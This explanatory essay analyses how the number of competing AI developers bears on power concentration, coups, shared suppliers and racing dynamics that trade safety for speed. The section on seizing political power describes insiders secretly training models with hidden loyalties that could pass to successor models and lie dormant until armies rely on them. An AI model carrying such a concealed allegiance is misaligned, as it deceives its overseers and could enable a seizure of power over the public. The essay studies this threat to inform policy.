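A developer decides how its models describe a disputed election, whose products they recommend and which requests they refuse. If one company's model answered most of a country's questions, that company would influence public opinion more than almost any newspaper has. When there are rival models, people can switch between them, and journalists and researchers can compare their answers.

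The protection that comes from having many developers depends on which models people use. Suppose eleven developers each offer an assistant, and one assistant answers 70% of the questions that voters ask about an election while the others answer 3% each. A slant in the largest would affect 70% of the answers. Users also have to notice a problem before they can respond by trying another model. They will notice if a model refuses a request, but they may never find out that it left out an argument.

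Chatbots from different developers may also give similar answers because the same government regulates them. China has many AI developers, but its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Switching from one Chinese chatbot to another therefore doesn't get a user a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Open-weight models offer a way around such limits. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

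Giving customers more developers to choose from can be harmful when a developer's refusal would protect people. If nine developers refuse to help a government track down its critics and a tenth agrees, the government buys from the tenth. A monopolist could block the project by refusing, although it could also do the tracking itself. Additional developers therefore limit what any one of them can impose on the public, but also make it harder for any one to stop a powerful customer.

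### Seizing political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, so soldiers or officials can stop one by refusing to take part. If AI systems did those people's jobs, the plotters would only need to control the systems.

A person or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly follow his personal orders. Someone inside a developer could secretly train its models to serve him, then wait until the army and the government relied on those models. These secret loyalties might pass to later models if the existing ones helped to train them. A developer's leaders could also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing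 weapons.

Rival developers are most useful when one group has exclusive access to a developer's most capable AI systems. If a second developer's systems are nearly as good, a government can use them to defend itself against that group. Rival developers help much less against a head of state who openly builds an obedient AI army, because that requires only one willing supplier. In that case, laws about what military systems may do, and people who are able to enforce those laws, matter more.

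With secret loyalties, additional developers have two opposing effects. Each one has experts who might expose a rival, but each is also another place where somebody could plant a loyalty. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody plants one at any given developer, and each rival independently has some chance of discovering it. The expected number that stay hidden is then the number of developers, times 0.02, times the chance that every rival misses it. These numbers are invented:

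| Developers | Hidden loyalties if each rival has a 40% chance of finding one | If each rival has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.077 |

Ten developers are much safer than one if detection of hidden loyalties is good, but almost four times as dangerous if it is poor, although each hidden loyalty would matter less if the government used several developers' models. Nobody knows the real chance of detection. Competitors can question each other's public models freely, but they rarely see the training data or the systems that a rival supplies to an army. Forethought also warns that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the internal checks that would catch a plot.

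### One Western project or several

Some proposals would go much further than a merger and combine all Western work on AGI into one project, or close every project except the leader. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson compare this with having several projects. By "Western" they mostly mean American, and they tentatively conclude that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power.

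A single combined AI project would have more resources than any of the separate projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government. The president can pay far more attention to one project than to five, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other, which would remove a check on both.

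Good design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and restricting the project's lobbying and media investments. But it considers such safeguards weaker than real competition. A developer with rivals has to offer good terms to survive, whereas a single project would do so only under a policy that somebody could later reverse.

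The comparison is less clear for the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke stronger and earlier attacks. Forethought doesn't conclude that either arrangement would be more secure.

Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who can leak secrets. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be safer unless the stronger attacks against it succeeded more than 41% of the time. However, this calculation counts all thefts equally, although stealing a fringe developer's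 model matters less than stealing the best one. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could require strong security from every developer, which would lower each one's 10% risk.

Another objection is that a single project would be slow. The note lists bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it could shrink the US lead over China, but a critic who wants more time for safety research would count it as a benefit. Davidson replied that he didn't favour bureaucracy that slows everything down and makes people less competent, since handling the transition to advanced AI will take competence. Historical comparisons don't settle whether a single project would be slow. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it had little earlier work on the atomic bomb to combine. Critics blame centralisation for decades of slow progress in fusion research, while others think fusion was too hard for the materials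 of the time.

The deepest disagreement is about the chance that AI systems themselves take control. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems with goals that their developers didn't intend) below 10%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a single project would cut this risk by a quarter but raise the risk of dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI is 8%, a single project lowers it by only two points, so several projects are the better choice. If the risk is 40%, a single project lowers it by ten points and is the better choice. Whether a single project would lower or raise the risk from misaligned AI is also in dispute, because China might respond to a single US project by speeding up.

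Some people who share the critics' fears of misaligned AI would still oppose a single project because they don't trust the officials who would choose its leader. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### Shared suppliers and investors

Developers that depend on the same suppliers are less independent than they look, though this section has so far counted each one as an independent centre of power. According to the OECD, the leading supplier's share of graphics processors, the chips most widely used to train AI, was 90% in 2023, and the largest cloud companies' share of cloud computing was 74%.

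A powerful supplier can take most of what customers would otherwise gain from competition among developers. Suppose a single chip supplier sells to all the developers in the Cournot example. The supplier now bears the $2 cost of each million tokens. It earns most by charging developers $6, however many there are, and the developers then add their own markup:

| Developers | Price per million tokens | Supplier's profit per year | All developers' earnings before fixed costs |
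|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $7 | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| 7 | $6.50 | $14 billion | $1.75 billion |

However many developers enter, the price never falls below $6, which is what a single company that did everything itself would charge. More competition among developers lowers the price a little, but it also raises the supplier's profit. If each developer has a fixed cost of $1 billion, this market supports three developers, compared with seven if they could buy computing at cost.

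Real developers have more options. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. This weakens Nvidia's hold, but it makes Anthropic dependent on two companies that also train models. Nvidia, Google and Amazon also all rely on TSMC to manufacture their leading chips. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, could hold back every frontier developer in the West at once.

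A supplier can also have power over more than prices. A cloud company could decide which developers get scarce chips first, and a government that controlled the company could make that decision for political reasons. Eight developers would be a weak check on an official who could order any of them cut off from computing.

Shared investors can also make rivals less independent. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains little when one cuts prices to take customers from the other. Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced they would invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic, respectively. Microsoft already owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral.

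Suppose the seven developers in the original example buy computing at cost, and each values a dollar of any rival's profit as much as 25 cents of its own. Each then sells less to avoid hurting the others. The price rises from $3 to $4.11, slightly more than three fully independent developers would charge, even though there are still seven companies and the HHI hasn't changed.

A small stake without votes or a board seat may give an investor too little influence to weaken competition between the companies it invests in. The evidence from other industries is also disputed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that shared shareholders raised US airfares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. For AI developers, the more immediate concern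 may be that an investor that supplies chips to several rivals can learn about all of their plans.

### How a small lead could grow

A market with several capable developers can also become concentrated. If the intelligence feedback loop described earlier is strong enough, a lead that hardly matters today could become decisive.

The leading developer's advantage in capability can grow even if the runner-up stays the same number of months behind. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the amount of useful research a developer's AI systems can do, doubles every six months. A developer with a three-month lead is then 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If AI-driven research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 2³, or eight, times as capable. With a doubling time of two weeks, it is about 90 times as capable.

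A developer with an eightfold advantage in research would still need chips, factories and people's cooperation to control a country, and it might run into problems that more research can't quickly solve. Its rivals could also copy it, but copying takes time. When capability doubles every month, a three-month delay that was once harmless leaves them with an eighth of the leader's capability.

Competition might also stop forcing the leading developer to share its progress. A developer whose rivals are close behind has to sell its best model or lose customers, but one that is far ahead can sell an older model that is still better than its rivals' and use its best model only for its own research.

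Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single winner is inevitable. They point out that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. They also suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing. A government would have to impose such a rule before the lead became large, while it could still enforce the rule against the leader.

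## How more competitors shift effort from safety to speed

In a patent race, several firms spend money to make the same discovery, and only the first to succeed profits from it. In the standard economic models, adding a competitor makes the discovery happen sooner. But it can either increase or decrease each firm's effort, depending on how firms pay for their research.

In Glenn Loury's model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for all its research at the start. A firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so it invests less. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead assumed that firms pay as they go and stop once one of them wins. An extra rival then makes the race likely to end sooner. Each firm spends faster because it has less time to win and expects to pay for less time.

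Suppose a firm's chance of success per year is proportional to the square root of its spending, and firms don't discount the future. If firms pay upfront, each spends 12.5% of the prize's value when two compete and 8% when five compete. If they pay as they go, each spends 78% more per year when five compete than when two do. AI developers pay in both ways. A company that has built a data centre has paid for it whether or not it wins, while one that rents compute by the month can stop paying.

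In both patent-race models, haste costs money but endangers nobody. Models of AI races add a danger that grows when developers hurry.

### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on or disputes the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The developer with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

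The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a score that depends mostly on capability, so it rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the least capable developer can beat the most capable one by dropping its precautions.

A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets low enmity as a weak first-mover advantage, or as concern about a disaster that would damage the wider economy.

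The risk depends on what developers know. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a developer can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All developers then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut also makes the developer's own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins. The developer stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

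se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, it rises from 50% with two developers to 80% with five. An extra rival makes each developer less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from having dropped precautions, while a cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount. For a given μ, the risk depends only on the product of e and n, so ten developers with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

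### When more competitors lower the risk

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Balancing the same gain and cost gives

se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. It enters because more capable rivals also take more precautions, which makes them easier to overtake. The solution is s = x/D, where D = e(n − 1) + 1. A developer with a capability of D or more takes every precaution, and a less capable one cuts safety in proportion to its shortfall.

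The most capable developer always wins in this case, so a disaster can happen only if every developer is below D. Averaging 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities gives the total risk:

(D/μ)ⁿ × 1/(n + 1) if μ is at least D

1 − nμ/((n + 1)D) if μ is less than D

In the upper formula, (D/μ)ⁿ is the chance that all the developers are below D, and 1/(n + 1) is the average risk when they are.

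With e = 0.5, D is 1.5 for two developers and 3 for five. If μ is 2, no developer can reach 3, so five developers always cut safety, and the risk rises from 19% with two developers to 44% with five. If μ is 5, the chance that both of two developers are below 1.5 is 0.3², or 9%, and the risk is a third of that, or 3%. The chance that all five are below 3 is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and the risk is a sixth of that, or 1.3%. More rivals make each developer less careful at any given capability, but they also make it likely that at least one developer is capable enough to win without cutting safety. The second effect outweighs the first once μ passes about 3.8.

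That benefit disappears when everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the gap between the two best developers, Δ, then matters. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. That would earn it about s − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level that the runner-up won't try to beat, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so it narrows as developers join. For μ of at least e, the total risk is

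1 − [μ − (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/μⁿ] / (e(n + 1))

The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases, with e = 0.5.

| What developers know | μ = 2, two developers | μ = 2, five developers | μ = 5, two developers | μ = 5, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous. They concluded that merging teams would usually reduce the danger, and that dividing them would reduce it only in very specific situations.

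### Does knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a score of 1.01 always beats one with 1.00. Luck matters more in real races, because some research bets pay off and others don't. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race between two developers in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with a developer's lead, and varies how decisive a small lead is. With a logistic curve, for example, a developer with a lead of 0.1 might win 52% of the time when luck matters a lot and 99% of the time when it matters little.

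In one study, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where the outcome depends mostly on capability rather than luck. Developers who learn that they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. As luck becomes more important, the second effect outweighs the first, and publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

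Emery and his co-authors also model a race in which the loser's AI can cause harm, as it could if several developers deploy their systems. This makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the less capable developers, which cut more corners on safety. Each developer is also tempted to rely on the others' precautions when safety depends on everyone's efforts.

### Splitting a fixed pool

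Developers in these models can be safer just by going slower. In the fixed-pool model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety also takes resources. As the number of firms grows, each firm puts a larger part of its share of the pool into speed.

Suppose firms evenly split a pool of a million chips. To use invented percentages, two firms might spend 60% of their chips on speed and the rest on safety, while four firms might spend 75% on speed. Going from two firms to four would then cut the industry's safety effort from 400,000 chips to 250,000. Because four firms would share that smaller total, each firm's safety effort would fall from 200,000 chips to 62,500. If only the winner's precautions protect the world, the drop in each firm's effort is the important one.

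In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, while a firm that lets a rival win can expect −60. Winning is better by 40, though every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. Winning would still be better by 40 if each firm lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, since the two figures would be −560 and −600.

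*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision. The paper proposes holding the firm that deploys liable, because that penalty, unlike the catastrophe, doesn't also fall on a firm that waits.

Giving every firm more computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms can then work on safety as well as speed, but raises the risk when the number is above it. A government that restricts chips could therefore make a market of two or three firms more dangerous, even though it would delay AGI. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would reduce the risk of a race, but it would also concentrate power further.

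A publicly funded project that put safety first could also lower the risk, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful, even though it would add a competitor to the race. The effect of a new developer therefore depends on its goals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that these policies improve welfare in some environments but not all.

### The prize and the shared danger

Developers go faster than would be best for the industry as a whole because they are competing for a commercial prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Gan separates these two causes in a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable.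 Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime and makes later AI systems less dangerous.

Let V be the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity.

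A developer that arrives a month earlier gains r, because it values money more the sooner it comes. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Here N is the number of developers, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds. The developer counts only its own share of the added danger, V/N. It stops speeding up when

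V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all developers move together, so nobody gets ahead. The industry takes all of the danger into account and stops delaying when V = r. With three developers and Gan's values (r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold for V is 0.25% under the common rule and 8.3% in a race. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

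This illustrative calibration assumes that three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then calculates what would change under a common rule. The rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, almost a complete halt, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

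Gan then changes the number of developers, each with its own compute:

| Developers | Danger a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

The table holds the industry's total hazard at a given pace constant, however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, having more competitors can make each one slow down, because each has a smaller chance of winning. By Gan's formula, the danger that a month's delay must remove is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 7.5% again for five. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, the most Gan tested.

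The two reasons for haste strengthen each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives too much weight to every other reason to hurry. With both present, three developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the risk is 75%. Without the contest, they would spend 0.33%, and the risk would be 12%. Without the hazard externality, they would spend 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%.

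If every developer published its findings on capabilities immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the pace the common rule would set, without being forced to.

Real releases are far from this ideal. Companies that publish an AI model's parameters often keep their methods private, and they may publish months after finishing the work. At Gan's value of κ, a four-month head start still multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.35. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign developers could use the findings.

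### One developer's restraint

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect: if only one of three developers adopts the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

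When one developer in a nearly equal race becomes slightly more cautious, its rivals' response depends on how many developers there are. With N developers, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. That threshold is 0 for two developers, so a little caution by one always makes the other more cautious. It rises to 3 for three developers and 15 for five, so with five, the others probably speed up unless the prize is very large.

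In Gan's model, each developer picks one pace and keeps to it, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment and so can respond to each other. A disaster can happen whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the level safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that they never exceed that level.

Suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow by 100% a year, and that a rival doing the same reduces this growth by 60 percentage points. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each gains half of 40 points, or 20 points of growth a year. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 100, or 50 points. If the hazard beyond the safety limit is constant, the outcome depends on how it compares with these two numbers:

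| Hazard of disaster while racing | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 20% a year | Race; they can't sustain lasting restraint |
| 20% to 50% a year | Either race or pace themselves |
| Above 50% a year | Pace themselves; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

So more danger makes restraint easier, but it makes no difference in the suicide region. The models differ on whether a firm's restraint changes what its rival does. Stopping achieves nothing if the rival will deploy anyway, but it can save both firms if the rival would stop too.

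Stronger rivalry would also leave firms with less to lose by slowing down together. If a racing rival reduced growth by 90 points instead of 60, the lower threshold would fall from 20% to 5%, because two racing firms would mostly cancel out each other's gains.

### Hidden progress and trust

Firms can respond to each other only if they can see what their rivals are doing. AI developers often have stronger models internally than those they have released, so rivals may learn of their progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models how a firm could use this delay to race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 50% a year and a hazard of 25% a year, restraint survives only if progress stays hidden for less than about seven months. If the hazard is 40% a year, restraint survives a delay of almost three years. Placing outside evaluators,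 such as staff from the research organisation METR, inside each company could shorten the delay.

Openness is therefore helpful in this model but dangerous in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Developers in that model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. Firms in this model choose repeatedly, so they can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

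Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop development but can't restart it. With perfect information, the firms stop by the time further development would add more to the danger than to profits. For example, if another month would raise a firm's profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of ending the industry, the firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

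This reasoning fails if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped or doubt that their rivals are rational. When detection is too slow, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, and when trust is low enough, it is the only equilibrium. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that although verification slows the race during development, it makes the final stage less stable.

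Fudenberg and Koh analyse delay and distrust with two firms, but both problems probably get worse with more firms. If a developer has nine rivals and is 95% sure that each one will stop, independently of the others, it is only 63% sure that all nine will.

### Unequal developers, smaller prizes and useful safety work

Most of these models treat developers as equals, at least before chance sets their capabilities. Real developers are far from equal, so the effect of adding one depends on how capable it is. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability in the Armstrong model, and e = 0.5. If the leader's capability is 2 and the runner-up's is 1.8, the gap is 0.2 and the leader's safety is 0.4, so the risk is 60%. Adding ten developers with a capability of 1 would not change that risk, but adding one with a capability of 1.95 would cut the gap to 0.05 and raise the risk to 90%.

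By that reasoning, most of the 47 developers the OECD counted have little effect on how carefully the leaders work, but one new frontier developer could have a large effect. Breaking up the leader could be worst of all if it produced two equally capable leaders. Developers behind the frontier matter more if their own systems can cause a disaster, as Emery and colleagues assume.

The value of a lead matters just as much. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start cuts the share of compute that racing developers spend on capability research from 50% to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Doubling the value raises their spending to the maximum and the risk to 81%. A lead is worth less when customers keep switching to the newest model. But a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might gain something worth much more than customers' money, and it is hard to judge how likely that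 is from current market shares.

All of these models also assume that safety work slows developers down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off. But some safety work makes products better, and developers would do that work even in a race. For example, training language models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

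When safety research becomes cheaper or more productive, developers use some of the improvement to go faster, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to that requirement lowers it to 4.1%.

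More competitors could even reduce recklessness, as they do in Polborn's contest. Similarly, extra rivals reduce each firm's spending in Loury's patent race. The claim that fragmentation increases risk is strongest when the new developers are close to the frontier, a small lead wins a large prize, and rivals can't see or respond to one another's restraint.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in an AI developer's own interest, because people overestimate what the winner would gain and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It therefore rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

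Whether the description fits depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. In an example with two developers, the payoffs are the same as earlier, 100 for building safe AGI and −100 for a catastrophe, and each developer has an even chance of winning if both race.

| What a developer and its rival do | Payoff if the risk is 40% | Payoff if the risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
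| It races and the rival stops | 20 | −20 |
| Both race | −10 | −40 |
| It stops and the rival races | −40 | −60 |

At 40%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, racing is better only if the rival also races, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The two developers can then agree to stop racing, and neither gains by breaking the agreement if the other keeps it. Each needs assurance that the other will comply, but neither has to be threatened with punishment.

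Fragmentation could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by making the race more dangerous. But a developer that broke the agreement would have no rival to hurry it, so it could take more precautions than in a race. If that reduced its risk from 60% to 40%, breaking the agreement would be worth 20 and developers would again be tempted to do it.

The leaders of two frontier developers have described their position as something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

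In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other, choosing repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

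Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These findings were exploratory, but they fit the models in which developers respond to each other's progress. However, the danger in this game fell only on the winner, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a disaster that affects everyone. It also didn't vary the number of competitors.

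*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors from two to five in the same kind of race, but used language models as the players. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed from one model to another. Models that could state the rules sometimes made mistakes about the current state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

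## How rivalry changes the date of release

In the race models above, competition changes how developers divide their resources between speed and safety. It can also change when they release a finished AI model.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice over two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Nobody knows at the start whether the system is safe. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as a firm releases it, and the firm then withdraws it, so the harm lasts only one period. Testing can miss an unsafe system but never flags a safe one.

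The unit of money is what a firm earns in one period from a safe system if it has the whole market.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a system is unsafe | 0.4 |
| L | Liability: what an unsafe system costs the firm that releases it | 2 |
| β | Chance that testing exposes an unsafe system | 1 |
| δ | Weight on the second period compared with the first | 1 |
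| ρ | Correlation between two firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0 or 1 |
| k | Share of the market that the first firm to release keeps after its rival joins | 0.9 |

### What a single firm would do

A firm without rivals compares two expected payoffs:

Release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

Test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

If it releases now, it earns profits in both periods when the system is safe and pays L when it isn't. If it tests first, it gives up the first period's profits, but it pays L only if the system is unsafe and the test misses the problem. If both payoffs are negative, it never releases. Otherwise, releasing now is better when

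λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L)

as long as releasing now is itself profitable. In the example, releasing now is worth 0.4 and testing first is worth 0.6, so the firm tests. If the test caught only half of unsafe systems, testing first would be worth just 0.2 and the firm would release now. The two options are equal when the test catches 75%. A firm with poor tests can therefore have a decent reason to release early, since it has no better way to find out whether its system is safe.

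The firm's choice may still be wrong for society, because the firm ignores both the harm beyond its own liability and what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Choi and colleagues show that these two errors cancel out when the firm's liability, L, equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe system and C is the customers' gain from a safe one. If C is 3 and D is 20, the right liability is 5. Liability for the full 20 would make the firm too cautious, and liability of only 2 would make it release too readily.

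### Two firms

Now suppose there are two firms. If both release in the same period, each gets half of the market, the profits and the liability. If one releases first and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other joins. If only one firm has a safe system, it ends up with the whole market.

With the values in the table, each firm can expect:

| What a firm and its rival do | Identical risks (ρ = 1) | Independent risks (ρ = 0) |
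|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| It releases now and the rival tests | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Both release now | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| It tests and the rival releases now | 0.06 | 0.28 |

For example, a firm that releases alone has a 60% chance of earning 1 in the first period and a 40% chance of losing 2, for an expected loss of 0.2. If the risks are identical and its system is safe, its rival's is safe too, so it keeps 90% of the market in the second period. That adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to its expected payoff, for a total of 0.34.

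With identical risks, each firm does better by releasing now, whether its rival waits (0.34 against 0.30) or releases (0.20 against 0.06). Both therefore release and get 0.20 each, though each would have got 0.30 if both had waited. This is the same race to the bottom as in the invented payoffs at the start, but here it follows from market shares and liability.

When the risks are independent, the game is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, in which either both firms test or both release. A firm does better by testing if its rival tests (0.42 against 0.36) and by releasing if its rival releases (0.32 against 0.28). Choi and colleagues describe the outcome where both release as a race driven by "fear of missing out". A believable rumour about a launch could be enough to start such a race.

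The reason is that releasing together is cheaper than releasing alone. A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected first-period loss of 0.2, while two firms that release together lose 0.1 each. The gain from not falling behind is the same in both cases:

δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (k − ½)

With independent risks this is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. With identical risks it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which covers the loss even for a firm that releases alone.

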